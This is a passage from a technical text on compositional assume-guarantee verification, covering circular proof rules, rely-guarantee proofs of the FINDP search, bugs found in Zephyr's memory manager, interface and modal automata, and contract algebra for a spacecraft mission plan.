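Namjoshi and Trefler had already published a circular rule in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000), which they expanded in 2010. They proved the rule sound and complete, and its premises treat the components separately. One of their examples behaves like two jugglers who face each other with a token in each hand. At every step, each juggler passes the token in the right hand to the other's left hand and moves the token in the left hand to their own right hand, so all four hands are always full. A circular rule that mentions only the left hands can't prove that both left hands are always full. It needs the premise that the first juggler's left hand is full now if both left hands were full at all earlier steps. This premise can't be proved, because that hand receives its token from the second juggler's right hand and the premise assumes nothing about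 right hands.

The remedy is to let the prover add helper properties H₁ and H₂, here "the first juggler's right hand is full" and "the second juggler's right hand is full". To prove that P₁ and P₂ always hold, the rule requires two things:

- For M₁ alone: if H₂ and P₂ held at every earlier step, then H₁ holds now, and P₁ holds now provided that H₂ does.
- For M₂ alone: if H₁ and P₁ held at every earlier step, then H₂ holds now, and P₂ holds now provided that H₁ does.

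Soundness follows by induction over time. If all four properties held at every earlier step, the two premises give H₁ and H₂ now, and these give P₁ and P₂ now. At the first step there are no earlier steps to check, so the same reasoning applies.

Namjoshi and Trefler show in the 2010 version of *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* that the rule is complete, meaning that suitable helpers exist whenever the composed system has the property. The helpers need to mention only the variables that the two components share, as long as any assumption about the outside also mentions only those variables. But their proof uses as each helper a full description of what the component can do at its interface, much like the full description of M₁ that makes the one-way rule complete. They acknowledge that completeness proofs of this kind are somewhat trivial. The rule saves work when the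 interface is narrow and someone finds a simple helper, a search that researchers have since partly automated.

This doesn't contradict Maier, because the two results use "complete" in different senses. For Namjoshi and Trefler, a rule is complete if the prover can always find helpers that make it work. For Maier, the properties are given, and the side condition has to hold whenever the premises and the conclusion do. Maier points out that a sound, compositional circular rule can be complete in Namjoshi and Trefler's sense only if it uses properties that don't appear in the conclusion. Machines 5 and 7 are an example. Let H₁ be "if the bell has rung, exactly five ticks came first", and let H₂ say the same with seven. Each machine satisfies its own helper, and a first ring would contradict at least one helper, so the bell never rings. The prover had to put into the helper the number that ten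 fixed questions couldn't determine.

Namjoshi and Trefler also show how to turn a proof by their circular rule into a proof by the one-way rule, and back. For the copying programs, the assumption in the one-way rule can be C's whole contract, "c stays 0 at least one step longer than d". C satisfies this contract with no assumption about d, and D keeps both variables at 0 in any system where the contract holds. The first of these proof steps does not depend on the second, although the second still needs the induction over time. Circular rules are therefore a convenience that lets engineers write contracts matching the back-and-forth between components.

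### Liveness in a processor

Some systems have liveness properties that depend on each other. In a processor with several execution units, an instruction in unit A may be waiting for a result from unit B, and a moment later B may be waiting for A. Proving that A always eventually delivers requires assuming that B does, and vice versa. McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999) gives a rule for such cases.

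Each property in the rule has the form "at every time t, p", where p may be about the future, such as "an instruction that is waiting at time t eventually finishes". When proving p at time t, one may assume the other properties at times up to t−1, and some of them at time t as well, provided that these same-time assumptions never form a loop. To check this, the user draws a graph with an arrow from each property to those whose proofs rely on it, and every cycle must contain at least one arrow with a delay of one step. For the electricity grid, where generators, demand and price depend on one another, this would mean that at least one of the three reacts to the others only after a step. Continuous time has no next step, so physical models that use it need other arguments.

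The rule avoids the problem of the missing first violation by looking at when a promise is made. A promise about the future may never fail at a definite moment, but if some promises go unkept, there is a first time at which one of those was made. The copying programs illustrate why the rule remains sound. Suppose C's guarantee is restated as "at every time t, c equals 1 at t or later". For t of at least 1 the proof works, because it may assume that d equals 1 at some time from t−1 on, and C copies that value one step later. At t = 0 there is no earlier time to assume anything about, and nothing in C's code makes c equal 1, so the proof correctly fails.

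McMillan's *Verification of an Implementation of Tomasulo's Algorithm by Compositional Model Checking* applies the rule to Tomasulo's algorithm, which runs instructions out of order so that execution units don't sit idle. Each arriving instruction goes into a slot called a reservation station. If a register already holds a value the instruction needs, the station takes the value. Otherwise it takes a tag that names the station whose instruction will produce the value, and waits for a result with that tag. Once the station has all its operands, it sends the instruction to an execution unit, and the station becomes free when the result comes back.

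That earlier paper proved the unit correct, meaning that it computes the same results as a machine that runs the instructions in order. Its proof also used circular reasoning with induction over time, but it covered only one fixed configuration at a time. In *Verification of Infinite State Systems by Compositional Model Checking*, McMillan proved correctness for any word size and any number of registers, stations and execution units.

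The liveness proof shows that every instruction in a reservation station eventually finishes. It uses two lemmas that rely on each other. One states that the operands of a waiting instruction eventually arrive, and the other that a waiting instruction eventually returns its result. This circular reasoning is sound because the instruction that produces a value always enters the unit at least one step before the instruction that consumes it. The proof that operands arrive for an instruction entering at time t therefore only needs to assume that instructions which entered by t−1 return their results. The proof that results return can assume that operands arrive without a delay, because one delay in the cycle is enough.

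McMillan then split the first lemma into cases, each about one producing station, one consuming station and one register. The model checker could ignore all the other stations and registers, and by symmetry only two cases remained, one where the producer and the consumer are the same station and one where they differ. The whole liveness proof consisted of five problems for the model checker, the largest with 20 state variables, or about a million states if each variable is a single bit. The run took 3.2 seconds on a 233 MHz Pentium II, not including the time McMillan spent finding the lemmas, the cases and the graph. The result holds for any number of registers, stations and execution units, but the proof assumes that the circuits that decide whose turn it is are fair.

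A slip in the liveness paper shows how easy it is to misstate these rules. The paper's prose forbids loops among the same-time assumptions, but its printed theorem applies this restriction to the wrong set of assumptions. Read literally, the theorem allows someone to assume a property at time t while proving the same property at time t, which would make it possible to prove anything. Mechanical checking is one protection against such errors. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, used the theorem prover PVS to verify that one of McMillan's rules is sound.

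The method also handled larger designs. In *Microarchitecture Verification by Compositional Model Checking*, Jhala and McMillan verified a processor design with most of the important features of microprocessors of the time. The processor predicted the outcome of branches, ran instructions early based on those predictions, and reordered memory operations. They report that each added feature lengthened the proof only slightly, and that interactions between the features didn't make it unmanageable.

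## A parallel search and rely-guarantee reasoning

Parallel programs often work together on one task and then stop. A standard example is FINDP, in which two processes look for the first element of an array that has some property p, such as being positive. One process searches the even positions and the other the odd ones. When one finds a match, it records the position in a variable that the other can read, so the other can stop once it has passed that position.

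```
et := N + 1;  ot := N + 1       (N is the length of the array A)

process EVEN                    process ODD
e := 2                          o := 1
while e < min(et, ot):          while o < min(et, ot):
    if p(A[e]): et := e             if p(A[o]): ot := o
    else:       e := e + 2          else:       o := o + 2

when both have stopped: return min(et, ot)
```

Suppose only positions 7 and 12 have the property. If ODD is quick, it sets `ot` to 7, and EVEN stops before reaching 12. If EVEN is quick, it sets `et` to 12, but ODD continues to 7. The answer is 7 either way. If no element has the property, the answer is N + 1.

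### Why preconditions and postconditions are not enough

When ODD runs alone, its postcondition is that `ot` is the first odd position with the property, or N + 1 if there is none. A version of ODD that first writes 1 into `ot`, changes it back to N + 1, and then searches as before would satisfy the same precondition and postcondition when run alone. But if EVEN reads `ot` while it is 1, EVEN stops at once, and the system misses a match at position 12. The postcondition describes only the final state, but EVEN can read `ot` before then.

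Hoare's rules also fail inside EVEN. In a program that runs alone, the loop test `e < min(et, ot)` still holds when the body starts, so a proof of the body can assume it. In FINDP, ODD may lower `ot` right after EVEN's test and make the condition false before the body starts.

### Rely and guarantee conditions

Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, added two conditions that describe changes. The resulting specification has five parts:

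- the program C;
- the precondition P, which holds at the start;
- the rely condition R, which every change made by the environment obeys;
- the guarantee condition G, which every change made by C obeys;
- the postcondition Q, which holds if C finishes.

R and G are relations between the state before a change and the state after it. With a prime marking the later value, `ot' <= ot` means that `ot` cannot increase. The environment may take any number of steps, including none, between two steps of C. R must therefore allow the state to stay the same, and whenever it allows two changes in a row, it must also allow their combined effect. Jones requires the same of G.

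C satisfies the specification if, whenever it starts with P true and the environment obeys R, it obeys G at every step and ends with Q true. In contract terms, P and R form the assumption, and G and Q form the guarantee. Jones takes a specification with no rely condition to mean that nothing else changes the shared variables, so ordinary program contracts are a special case.

An assertion is *stable* under R if no change that R allows can make it false. Formally, if the assertion holds in a state s, and R relates s to s′, then it holds in s′. Under `ot' <= ot`, for example, "`ot` is at most 7" is stable and "`ot` is at least 7" is not. Every assertion that a proof of C uses between two steps must be stable, since the environment may act between them.

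The parallel rule then combines two processes. Suppose C₁ satisfies its specification with P₁, R₁, G₁ and Q₁, and C₂ satisfies its own with P₂, R₂, G₂ and Q₂. The composition C₁ ∥ C₂ satisfies a specification with P, R, G and Q if:

- P implies P₁ and P₂;
- every change that R or G₂ allows is one that R₁ allows;
- every change that R or G₁ allows is one that R₂ allows;
- every change that G₁ or G₂ allows is one that G allows;
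- Q₁ and Q₂ together imply Q.

The second and third conditions are circular, because each process's guarantee helps discharge the other's rely. The circular reasoning is sound for the same reason as with "always 0", since one process would have to break its guarantee first, while its rely still held.

### The proof of FINDP

EVEN's specification, in slightly simplified form, is:

```
precondition    et = N + 1
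rely            A' = A  and  et' = et  and  ot' <= ot
guarantee       A' = A  and  ot' = ot  and
                (et' = et  or  (et' < et and p(A[et'])))
postcondition   no even position below min(et, ot) has property p
```

The precondition leaves out `ot` because ODD may lower it before EVEN takes its first step. ODD's specification is the same with the roles swapped. The proof has four steps.

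1. *The conditions fit together.* ODD's guarantee is that it leaves `A` and `et` alone and only ever lowers `ot`, which is everything that EVEN relies on. The same holds the other way round.

2. *EVEN's loop keeps its guarantee.* The loop invariant is that no even position below `e` has the property. It is true at the start, when `e` is 2, and it is stable because no other process changes `A` or `e`. After a successful test, EVEN can't keep the fact `e < min(et, ot)`, but it can keep the weaker fact `e < et`, which is stable because only EVEN writes `et`. If A[e] has the property, EVEN therefore lowers `et` to a position with the property, as its guarantee requires. Otherwise it has ruled out position `e` and can move on by two.

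3. *EVEN's postcondition holds.* The loop ends when `e >= min(et, ot)`. This is stable, since ODD can only lower `ot` further. Together with the invariant, it means that no even position below `min(et, ot)` has the property.

4. *The answer is right.* The two postconditions together rule out every position below `min(et, ot)`. It remains to show that `min(et, ot)` is itself a match, or N + 1. Jones uses what he calls a dynamic invariant, a fact that is true at the start and that every step allowed by either guarantee preserves. Here it is that `et` and `ot` each equal N + 1 or a position with the property.

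The version of ODD that briefly writes 1 into `ot` now fails verification without reference to EVEN, because it lowers `ot` to a position that may not have the property and then raises it again.

This proof assumes that the processes stop. They do, because each pass of a loop either advances two positions or makes the test fail permanently. KIV's *Rely-Guarantee Proofs for Total Correctness of Sieve and Findp* includes termination in a machine-checked proof.

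Jones reached this program in two stages, and the second went less smoothly than he had hoped. He first proved a design in which any number of processes share a single variable `t` that holds the best position so far, relying only on `t` never rising. He then replaced `t` with the pair `et` and `ot`, whose minimum plays the role of `t`. But EVEN relies on `et` staying unchanged as well as on the minimum never rising, and the first design had no way to express the condition on `et`. Because EVEN now assumed more than the original process, the step did not refine that process's contract, and Jones had to prove again that the processes' conditions were compatible. The new proof was easy, but the first one had not covered the change in how the program stores its data.

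### Checking every step against every assertion

Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, had already proved correct a version of this program that looks for the first positive element. In their method, one writes a proof of each process as if it ran alone, with an assertion before every statement. Then one checks that no assignment in either process can make an assertion in the other's proof false. If none can, the proofs remain valid when the processes run together.

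For FINDP, this took one nontrivial check in each direction. The only assertion in EVEN's proof that mentions `ot` is `e >= min(et, ot)`, and ODD's only assignment that affects it lowers `ot`, so it stays true. The method is shorter than Jones's here. Owicki and Gries also argue that it is more reliable than imagining the possible orders of events, because it is easy to overlook an order, while the list of assertions and assignments is fixed and can be checked mechanically.

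The list grows quickly, though. Two processes with 100 assignments and 100 assertions each need up to 20,000 checks. In rely-guarantee reasoning, one checks each assertion for stability against a single rely condition and each assignment against a single guarantee condition. That takes about 400 checks, plus a comparison of the conditions with each other. The reduction depends on finding a short relation that covers all the other process's steps.

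Jones objected mainly to the order of work in the Owicki-Gries method. Its checks need the finished code of both processes, so a check can fail at the end and invalidate all the work built on a wrong assumption. He wanted developers to decide first what interference to allow, then write each process from its own specification. If a programmer later rewrites ODD, for example to read `et` only on every tenth pass, EVEN's proof stays valid as long as the new ODD meets the old specification. The Owicki-Gries checks would have to be redone for every changed line.

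### Auxiliary variables

In their basic form, both methods fail on some simple programs. Suppose that `x` starts at 0 and two processes each add 1 to it in one uninterruptible step. The final value is 2. But the first process can rely only on something like "`x` may rise", because the value of `x` alone doesn't show whether the second process has already added its 1. A relation that allows `x` to rise from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 also allows both rises in a row, so the first process must allow for two additions by the second, and the proof can't exclude a final value of 3.

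The remedy is to add variables that exist only for the proof. Let `a` and `b` start at 0, and let each process set its own variable to 1 in the same step in which it adds to `x`. The first process now relies on `a` and `x - b` staying the same. Its assertion before the step is `a = 0` and `x = b`, and its assertion afterwards is `a = 1` and `x = 1 + b`. Both assertions are stable. When both processes have finished, `b` is also 1, so `x` is 2. The program never reads `a` or `b`, so deleting them does not affect the rest of its behavior. Owicki and Gries call these *auxiliary variables* and give a rule for removing them after the proof. More recent papers often call them ghost variables.

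Auxiliary variables make the contracts less independent, because the first process's rely condition now refers to a record of the second process's progress, which is not part of the program's actual interface.

### Libraries and operating systems

A rely condition covers all the shared memory, even if a process uses only a small part of it. Separation logic, a later extension of Hoare's logic, lets a proof about a piece of code mention only the memory that the code uses, and has a symbol for the claim that two regions don't overlap. RGSep combines the two approaches, using rely and guarantee conditions for shared memory and separation logic for memory that belongs to one process. Wickerson, Dodds and Parkinson (2010) built stability into the form of the assertions in such proofs, which let them verify a concurrent library without knowing what the programs that use it will do. They applied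 their approach to the memory manager of Version 7 Unix and found a twenty-year-old bug.

Others have formalised the method in proof assistants. Prensa Nieto (2003) did so in Isabelle and proved mechanically that its rules are sound. FINDP remains a test case for such systems. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory FindP*, another Isabelle proof, lists eleven earlier treatments going back to 1969. Its central lemma is step 1 of the proof above, that each process's guarantee lies within the other's assumption. *Algebraic Principles for Rely-Guarantee Style Concurrency Verification Tools* (2013) remarks on how many small proof goals even this small program produces.

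Zhao and Sanán (2020) applied the method to the memory management of Zephyr, a real operating system for small devices. Zephyr keeps memory in large blocks. When a thread (one of the processes running on the device) asks for less than a whole block, Zephyr splits the block into four, and it merges the parts when all four are free again. Lists and bitmaps record which blocks of each size are free. To keep the system responsive, Zephyr locks these records only briefly, so one thread can interrupt another in the middle of a request.

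The central property is an invariant, which includes that blocks never overlap, that no memory gets lost, and that the lists agree with the bitmaps. The guarantee of the services that allocate and free memory is that a thread's steps preserve this invariant, leave the configuration of the memory pools alone, and don't touch other threads' local variables. Each thread relies on the others for the same. Zhao and Sanán wrote a detailed model of the code in Isabelle and tried to prove these conditions. The attempt exposed three bugs in the C code:

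- *A block of the wrong size.* Suppose a thread asks for 64 bytes when the smallest free block has 256. The code takes that block and then splits it, but only if the list of free 64-byte blocks is still empty. If another thread has just freed a 64-byte block, the split doesn't happen. The first thread gets 256 bytes, which the system records as 64. When the thread returns the block, the other 192 bytes are lost.
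- *An early return.* A thread can ask to wait until memory is available. If another thread took the block it was about to get, the service returned an error instead of trying again.
- *An endless loop.* If a thread that was willing to wait asked for more than the largest possible block, the service kept trying forever.

The first bug is a failure of stability, because the code depended on a list staying empty while other threads could add to it. Ordinary testing could easily miss it, since it occurs only if another thread frees a block of exactly the right size at the right moment. According to *Rely-guarantee Reasoning about Concurrent Reactive Systems* (2023), which describes the framework behind the proof, the first two bugs were critical, and the developers have repaired them. Zhao and Sanán also proved that the same design satisfies integrity, a security property, but the proofs of what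 the services should do revealed the problems.

The C code has only about 400 lines, and the proof is about a handwritten model of it rather than the code itself. The model closely follows version 1.8.0, from 2017. The proof does not rule out errors in the translation from C to the model, or in the compiler.

### A garbage collector that needs more

FINDP is an easy case. *The Complexity of Interference* (Yatapanage, 2026) puts it in a class of programs whose processes work mostly in parallel and interfere only when they write their results. Algorithms without locks are harder. The paper's example is a garbage collector designed by Mordechai Ben-Ari, which reclaims unused memory while the main program keeps running.

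Memory consists of nodes that point to one another. The collector marks the nodes that the program can still reach, in repeated passes, and then frees the unmarked ones. For example, the collector may have just checked node A, which points to nothing, when the program makes A point to C and deletes B's pointer to C. The collector moves on to B, finds no pointer there, and never marks C, so it would free C although A still points to it. To prevent this, the program has to mark C right after redirecting the pointer, before it changes anything else. This raises the number of marked nodes, so the collector makes another pass.

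The collector thus relies on three events happening in a particular order. A rely condition compares the state before and after a sequence of environment steps, so it can't express what happens in between. An earlier proof by Jones and Yatapanage added a ghost variable holding the node that the program still had to mark. This worked, but it made the collector's contract depend on details of how the program operates.

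Yatapanage instead asks why the collector needs the marking at all. Suppose that, in the set of nodes the collector has finished with, the marked ones point only to marked nodes. After the program's next step, either any unmarked node they now point to must still be reachable by a route the collector has yet to check, or the number of marked nodes must have risen, so that there will be another pass. This set is private to the collector, so the program's guarantee shouldn't mention it. The solution is to prove the claim about the program's steps for every set of nodes that meets the starting condition, so that the program's side of the proof never has to identify the collector's set. That set is one of those covered, so the rely condition follows.

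This avoids the ghost variable in the collector's contract, but someone still has to find a property that holds for all such sets. Yatapanage expects the technique to work for other algorithms, though the paper demonstrates it only on this one.

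## A message service and the theory of interface automata

The garbage collector was hard to verify because it relied on events happening in a particular order, and a rely condition can't express order. Interface automata, which Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger proposed in 2001, describe order directly. An interface automaton is a set of states with steps between them, each labelled with a message that the component sends or receives. The automaton contains both halves of a contract. The assumption is that the environment never sends a message the component can't accept in its current state. The guarantee is that the component sends only the messages listed for that state.

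### The service and its client

De Alfaro and Henzinger's example is a service that delivers messages over an unreliable network. It takes a message from a client and passes it to the network. If the network rejects the message, the service tries once more. It then reports success or failure to the client. In the lists below, a question mark means the component receives the message, and an exclamation mark means the component sends it.

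```
Service
0  idle                  msg?  -> 1
1  has a message         send! -> 2
2  waiting for network   ack?  -> 5      nack? -> 3
3  refused once          send! -> 4
4  waiting again         ack?  -> 5      nack? -> 6
5  delivered             ok!   -> 0
6  refused twice         fail! -> 0

Client
A  ready                 msg!  -> B
B  waiting               ok?   -> A
```

The network answers `ack` if it accepts a message and `nack` if it refuses. The client's interface lists `fail` as a possible input, but neither of the client's states accepts it, so the client assumes it will never receive `fail`. The service, in turn, assumes that the client won't send a second message before it has an answer to the first, because only the service's state 0 accepts `msg`.

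Each state of the composition is a pair of states, one from each component. A message from one component to the other becomes an internal step, hidden from the outside, while messages to and from the network stay visible.

1. In (0, A) the client sends `msg`, which leads to (1, B).
2. In (1, B) the service sends the message to the network, which leads to (2, B).
3. In (2, B) the network answers. An `ack` leads to (5, B), where the service reports `ok` and both return to (0, A). A `nack` leads to (3, B).
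4. In (3, B) the service tries again, which leads to (4, B).
5. In (4, B) an `ack` leads to (5, B) as before, and a `nack` leads to (6, B).
6. In (6, B) the service can send `fail`, which the client doesn't accept.

A state in which one component can send a message that the other can't accept, such as (6, B), is an *illegal state*. The composition can reach seven of the fourteen pairs, and of those only (6, B) is illegal.

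### Pessimists and optimists

On the pessimistic view, two interfaces are incompatible if some environment leads them to an illegal state. The client and the service are therefore incompatible, because a network that refuses twice leads them to one. On the optimistic view, two interfaces are compatible if some environment keeps them out of every illegal state. A network that never refuses does this for the client and the service, so they are compatible, provided that they run on a suitable network.

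De Alfaro and Henzinger chose the optimistic view. Henzinger's lecture slides, *What is an Interface?*, explain the choice with a component that divides x by y. One possible specification is "if y is not zero, then z is x divided by y". It allows every environment but leaves the result unspecified when y is zero, just as the washing machine's contract promises nothing at 400 volts. Another is "y is not zero, and z is x divided by y". An environment that may supply a zero violates this specification, and a compiler can reject that environment, much as it rejects a program that passes text to a routine for numbers. Henzinger reads interfaces in this second way. An interface already excludes some environments, so it would be odd to reject a pair of interfaces because the pair excludes some too.

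### Computing the new assumption

The optimistic view is useful only if someone works out which environments are suitable. Henzinger gives an algorithm for this:

1. Build the composition and mark its illegal states.
2. Mark every state from which the environment can't prevent a step into a marked state, and repeat this until there is nothing left to mark.
3. If the initial state is marked, the interfaces are incompatible. Otherwise, delete the marked states, and what remains is the composed interface.

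The environment can't prevent a step if the components take it by themselves, either internally or by sending a message. It can prevent a step that needs a message from outside, by not sending that message. Here the only step into (6, B) is the `nack` in (4, B), which the network can withhold. Nothing else gets marked, and six states remain:

```
(0,A)  internal msg -> (1,B)
(1,B)  send!        -> (2,B)
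(2,B)  ack?         -> (5,B)      nack? -> (3,B)
(3,B)  send!        -> (4,B)
(4,B)  ack?         -> (5,B)
(5,B)  internal ok  -> (0,A)
```

State (4, B) no longer accepts a `nack`, so the composed interface assumes that the network never refuses twice in a row. Neither original interface contains this assumption, because the service can handle two refusals and the client has no contact with the network. The Ariane project lacked a similar assumption about the trajectory of the whole rocket, which should have been derived from a limit on one conversion routine.

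The marking can also spread back to the initial state. In *Interface Input/Output Automata*, Larsen, Nyman and Wąsowski (2006) consider a service that answers every request with `fail`. The client's first message leads straight to an illegal state, and no environment can prevent this because the client sends the message without outside help. The interfaces are therefore incompatible on either view.

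Henzinger describes the check as a game. The environment tries to avoid the illegal states while the components make any moves their interfaces allow, and the interfaces are compatible if the environment has a winning strategy. Solving the game takes time proportional to the size of the composition. That size can still grow very large if there are many interfaces, although an interface is usually much smaller than the component it describes.

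Assumptions about values propagate in the same way. Suppose a component takes two numbers x and y and requires y to be 0 whenever x is 0. If another component that can produce any number supplies x, then x may be 0, so y must always be 0. If the other component supplies y instead, then y may be nonzero, so x must never be 0. In both cases the new assumption is the weakest condition on the remaining input that makes the original assumption hold for every value the other component can produce.

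Optimistic compatibility is a weak property because it means only that some suitable environment exists. A real network may refuse many times in a row, so someone still has to prove that the one in use doesn't. If the network is another component with its own interface, the same algorithm can check this. If that network may refuse every attempt, the composition of all three components can reach an illegal state. No environment remains to prevent this, so the marking spreads back to the initial state, and the optimistic and pessimistic approaches give the same result for a closed system.

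Larsen and colleagues write the assumption and the guarantee as two separate automata. They point out that composing two such interfaces by composing the assumptions with each other and the guarantees with each other is unsound, because components that each meet their own interface can then violate the result. They start from what a composed interface has to achieve. Teams that build the components independently should end up with a system that meets it, the components should never violate each other's assumptions in a permitted environment, and the order of composition shouldn't matter. An interface that permitted only an environment that never sends anything would satisfy these requirements for any compatible pair, but it would be useless. They therefore choose the assumption that permits the most, and prove that it exists whenever the interfaces are compatible. For the client and the retrying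 service, this assumption is again that the network never refuses twice.

Separate automata also let engineers combine one guarantee with several assumptions. Larsen and colleagues suggest that if a particular customer's network never refuses at all, a compiler could use this assumption to remove the service's code for handling refusals.

### Replacing a component

For interface automata, refining a contract means accepting at least the same inputs and producing at most the same outputs. *Alternating refinement* makes this precise state by state. A state p of the new automaton refines a state q of the old one if:

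- for every input that q accepts, p accepts it too, and the state p moves to refines the state q moves to;
- for every output that p can send, q can send it too, possibly after some internal steps, and again the resulting state of the new automaton refines that of the old.

The new automaton refines the old one if its initial state refines the old initial state. This refinement is called "alternating" because the new component has to match the old one's inputs, while the old one has to match the new one's outputs. Ordinary refinement of closed systems goes in only one direction, requiring that the new system do nothing the old one couldn't.

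Henzinger's example is a service that also accepts `once`, a request for messages that are worth only one attempt. It refines the original service because it handles `msg` exactly as before, and old clients never send `once`. A service that makes three attempts does not refine the original, even though it looks like an improvement to the client. After the second refusal it sends the message to the network again, whereas the original could only report `fail`, and a network built for the old interface may not accept a third attempt.

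If two interfaces are compatible, and each team builds a component that refines its own interface, then the components are compatible and together refine the composed interface. This requires that no new input of one component, such as `once`, is a message that the other already sends. Henzinger calls the property top-down because it lets a designer fix the interfaces first and then hand out the work. Most earlier theories had the bottom-up version, in which if finished components work together, their simplified descriptions do too. That suits verification, where the components already exist.

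### What an interface automaton can't require

A component that accepts every input and never sends anything refines every interface automaton with the same messages, because it accepts all the required inputs and has no outputs that could violate the second condition. Lüttgen and Vogler (2013), in *Modal Interface Automata*, call this component the black hole. A delivery service that takes messages and discards them therefore conforms to the interface above. A client that never sends a message also conforms to its interface.

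The rule for outputs makes sense when an output is a request, since a component that asks less of others does them no harm. But an output can also be an answer, as Larsen, Nyman and Wąsowski (2007), in *Modal I/O Automata for Interface and Product Line Theories*, argue, and a service that stops answering is useless. Their remedy comes from modal specifications, which Kim Larsen had studied since the 1980s. A modal specification has two kinds of transition. A *may* transition is allowed, and a *must* transition is required. Everything required must also be allowed. Here is a service with two states:

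```
0  idle    msg? (must) -> 1
1  busy    ok!  (must) -> 0       log! (may) -> 1
```

Refinement now requires every must transition of the old specification to have a matching must transition in the new one, and every may transition of the new specification to have a matching may transition in the old one. In a finished component, every may transition is also a must transition, since a component either can take a step or can't.

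| Service | Conforms? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| answers messages and never logs them | yes | logging is optional |
| logs some messages and can always answer | yes | both steps are allowed |
| accepts a message and then stops | no | the `ok` is missing |
| sometimes sends `fail` when busy | no | `fail` is not allowed |

If every input is a must and every output is a may, the result is essentially an interface automaton, and the service that stops would conform. Larsen and colleagues prove that alternating refinement is this special case of modal refinement.

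They also say that modal interfaces can express liveness properties, which is true only in a loose sense. A must transition has to be available, but the component never has to take it. The service in the second row would still conform if it logged the same message forever, as long as it was always able to answer. Proving that an answer eventually comes requires a further assumption, such as that the service doesn't ignore an available step forever.

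The distinction also lets designers be more specific about inputs. In Larsen and colleagues' more detailed delivery service, every version must pass a message on to the network, because the service would otherwise be pointless. Versions may ask the hardware for the status of the link, but some can do without it. They may also accept a second refusal, but they do not have to cope with a link that fails twice.

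The same paper also treats modal specifications as descriptions of a product line, a family of similar products built from common parts. Composing two interfaces should remove every state from which *some* pair of conforming components could reach an error by themselves. For product lines, a state should be removed only if *every* pair would reach an error from it, because the manufacturer can choose a pair that works. If the client can't accept `fail`, the interface reading excludes any message that the physical link is down. The product-line reading allows that message because some version of the delivery service can receive it without reporting a failure.

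Lüttgen and Vogler report that composition does not preserve the refinement relation of the 2007 paper. A designer could replace a component with one that refines it and get a system that doesn't refine the original, which defeats the purpose of refinement. Raclet and colleagues had already found a related error. Lüttgen and Vogler repair the problem with a variant in which each input is either required or implicitly allowed.

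### Merging two requirements

So far each component has had one interface. In practice, several people write requirements for the same component, for example one for function and another for security, and the component must meet them all. The operation that merges these requirements is *conjunction*.

Conjunction is easy for plain interface automata. The merged automaton accepts any input that either automaton accepts and sends only outputs that both allow. Two such requirements can never contradict each other, because interface automata cannot require an output. The black hole, which accepts every input and sends nothing, therefore satisfies both.

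For modal specifications, a step is a must in the merged specification if either requirement makes it a must, and a may only if both allow it. Suppose a customer and an auditor both write requirements for the busy state of the small service:

- The customer requires that `ok` be available and allows logging.
- The auditor requires that `log` be available and allows `ok`.

The merged requirement is that both be available. But if the auditor forbids `ok` until the service has logged the message, `ok` becomes required and forbidden in the same state. No component can satisfy this, so conjunction removes the busy state. The idle state is required to accept `msg`, but that step would lead to the removed state, so conjunction removes the idle state too, leaving no states. The two people find out that their requirements conflict before anyone has built the service. They could resolve the conflict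 by requiring `ok` only after the log entry.

Benveniste and colleagues apply this to a parking garage. Their requirements include both limits on what may happen (a closed entry gate may not open unless the system has issued a ticket) and statements of what must happen (the gate must open when the system issues a ticket). They translate each requirement into a small modal specification and merge them, first within each topic (the gates, the payment, the supervisor) and then across topics. The supervisor's eleven one-sentence requirements merge into a specification with more than a hundred states. Few people would want to write or read an automaton that large, so the sentences remain the version that people can review.

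### Circular reasoning without special rules

Circular proofs about programs that run side by side usually need a side condition. Siirtola, Tripakis and Heljanko (2015), in *When Do We (Not) Need Complex Assume-Guarantee Rules?*, compare two settings. In labelled transition systems, which are automata that don't distinguish inputs from outputs, some assume-guarantee rules are unsound, and the basic rule of replacing each component by its specification can't take the place of all the sound ones. For interface automata, they show that all assume-guarantee rules are sound and that one simple rule, whose premises all have the form "component i refines interface i", can replace them.

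The two programs that copy each other's variables show why this works. If each write is treated as a message, the interface for program C accepts only zeros from D and sends only zeros, and the interface for D does the same with C. Program C refines its interface, because refinement tests C only on inputs that the interface accepts, and C sends a 1 only after receiving one. D refines its interface for the same reason, and the interfaces are compatible, so neither program ever sends a 1. The reasoning is circular, but it is sound because the definition of refinement contains the necessary induction over time. The unsound argument about "eventually 1" can't be made here, because an interface automaton can't require an output.

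Maier's bell-ringing machines also fall outside this setting, because they ring only if both take the step together, whereas in interface automata each output belongs to a single component. Siirtola and colleagues conclude that complex rules are unnecessary if one can model the components as interface automata. They also show how to convert proofs by their general rule for labelled transition systems into proofs by the simple rule, so switching to interface automata need not mean redoing the proofs from scratch.

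### Early uses

Henzinger places interface checking between type checking and full verification, both in difficulty and in how much programmers have to write. He lists four early applications. One is an extension of Java with a compatibility checker in JBuilder, a commercial programming environment. Another provides interfaces for TinyOS, an operating system for ad-hoc networks of small devices. The other two concern hardware: the PCI bus, which connects a computer to devices such as network cards, and the Time-Triggered Architecture for safety-critical embedded systems, whose interfaces include timing constraints. These applications go beyond textbook examples, but Henzinger gives no figures for errors found or time saved.

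## A spacecraft mission plan and the algebra of contracts

Composing the message service with its client produced an assumption about the network that neither interface contained. Engineers would like the same kind of result for quantities such as voltage or battery charge, which are easier to describe with inequalities than with states and messages. Rouquette, Pinto and Incer (2024), in *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, tried this on a small spacecraft that must approach an asteroid. They wrote a contract for each of its tasks, such as charging the battery, and computed contracts for whole mission plans. They used Pacti, an open-source tool that Incer, Badithela and colleagues describe in *Pacti* (2023). Pacti relies on an algebra of contracts, a set of operations that take contracts and produce a new one.

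### Contracts as sets of behaviours

In this theory a behaviour assigns a value to every variable, or a history of values if time matters. A component is the set of behaviours it allows. A resistor allows the pairs of voltage and current that obey Ohm's law, and an ideal 12-volt battery allows the pairs in which the voltage is 12. When two components are connected, the resulting system allows only the behaviours that both allow, which in this example is a single pair.

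The assumption A and the guarantee G are also sets of behaviours. A component satisfies the contract (A, G) if each of its behaviours is in G or outside A. So replacing G with "G or not A", which is called *saturation*, doesn't change which components satisfy the contract. The washing machine's saturated guarantee is "the door never opens on a full drum, or the supply is outside 220 to 240 volts".

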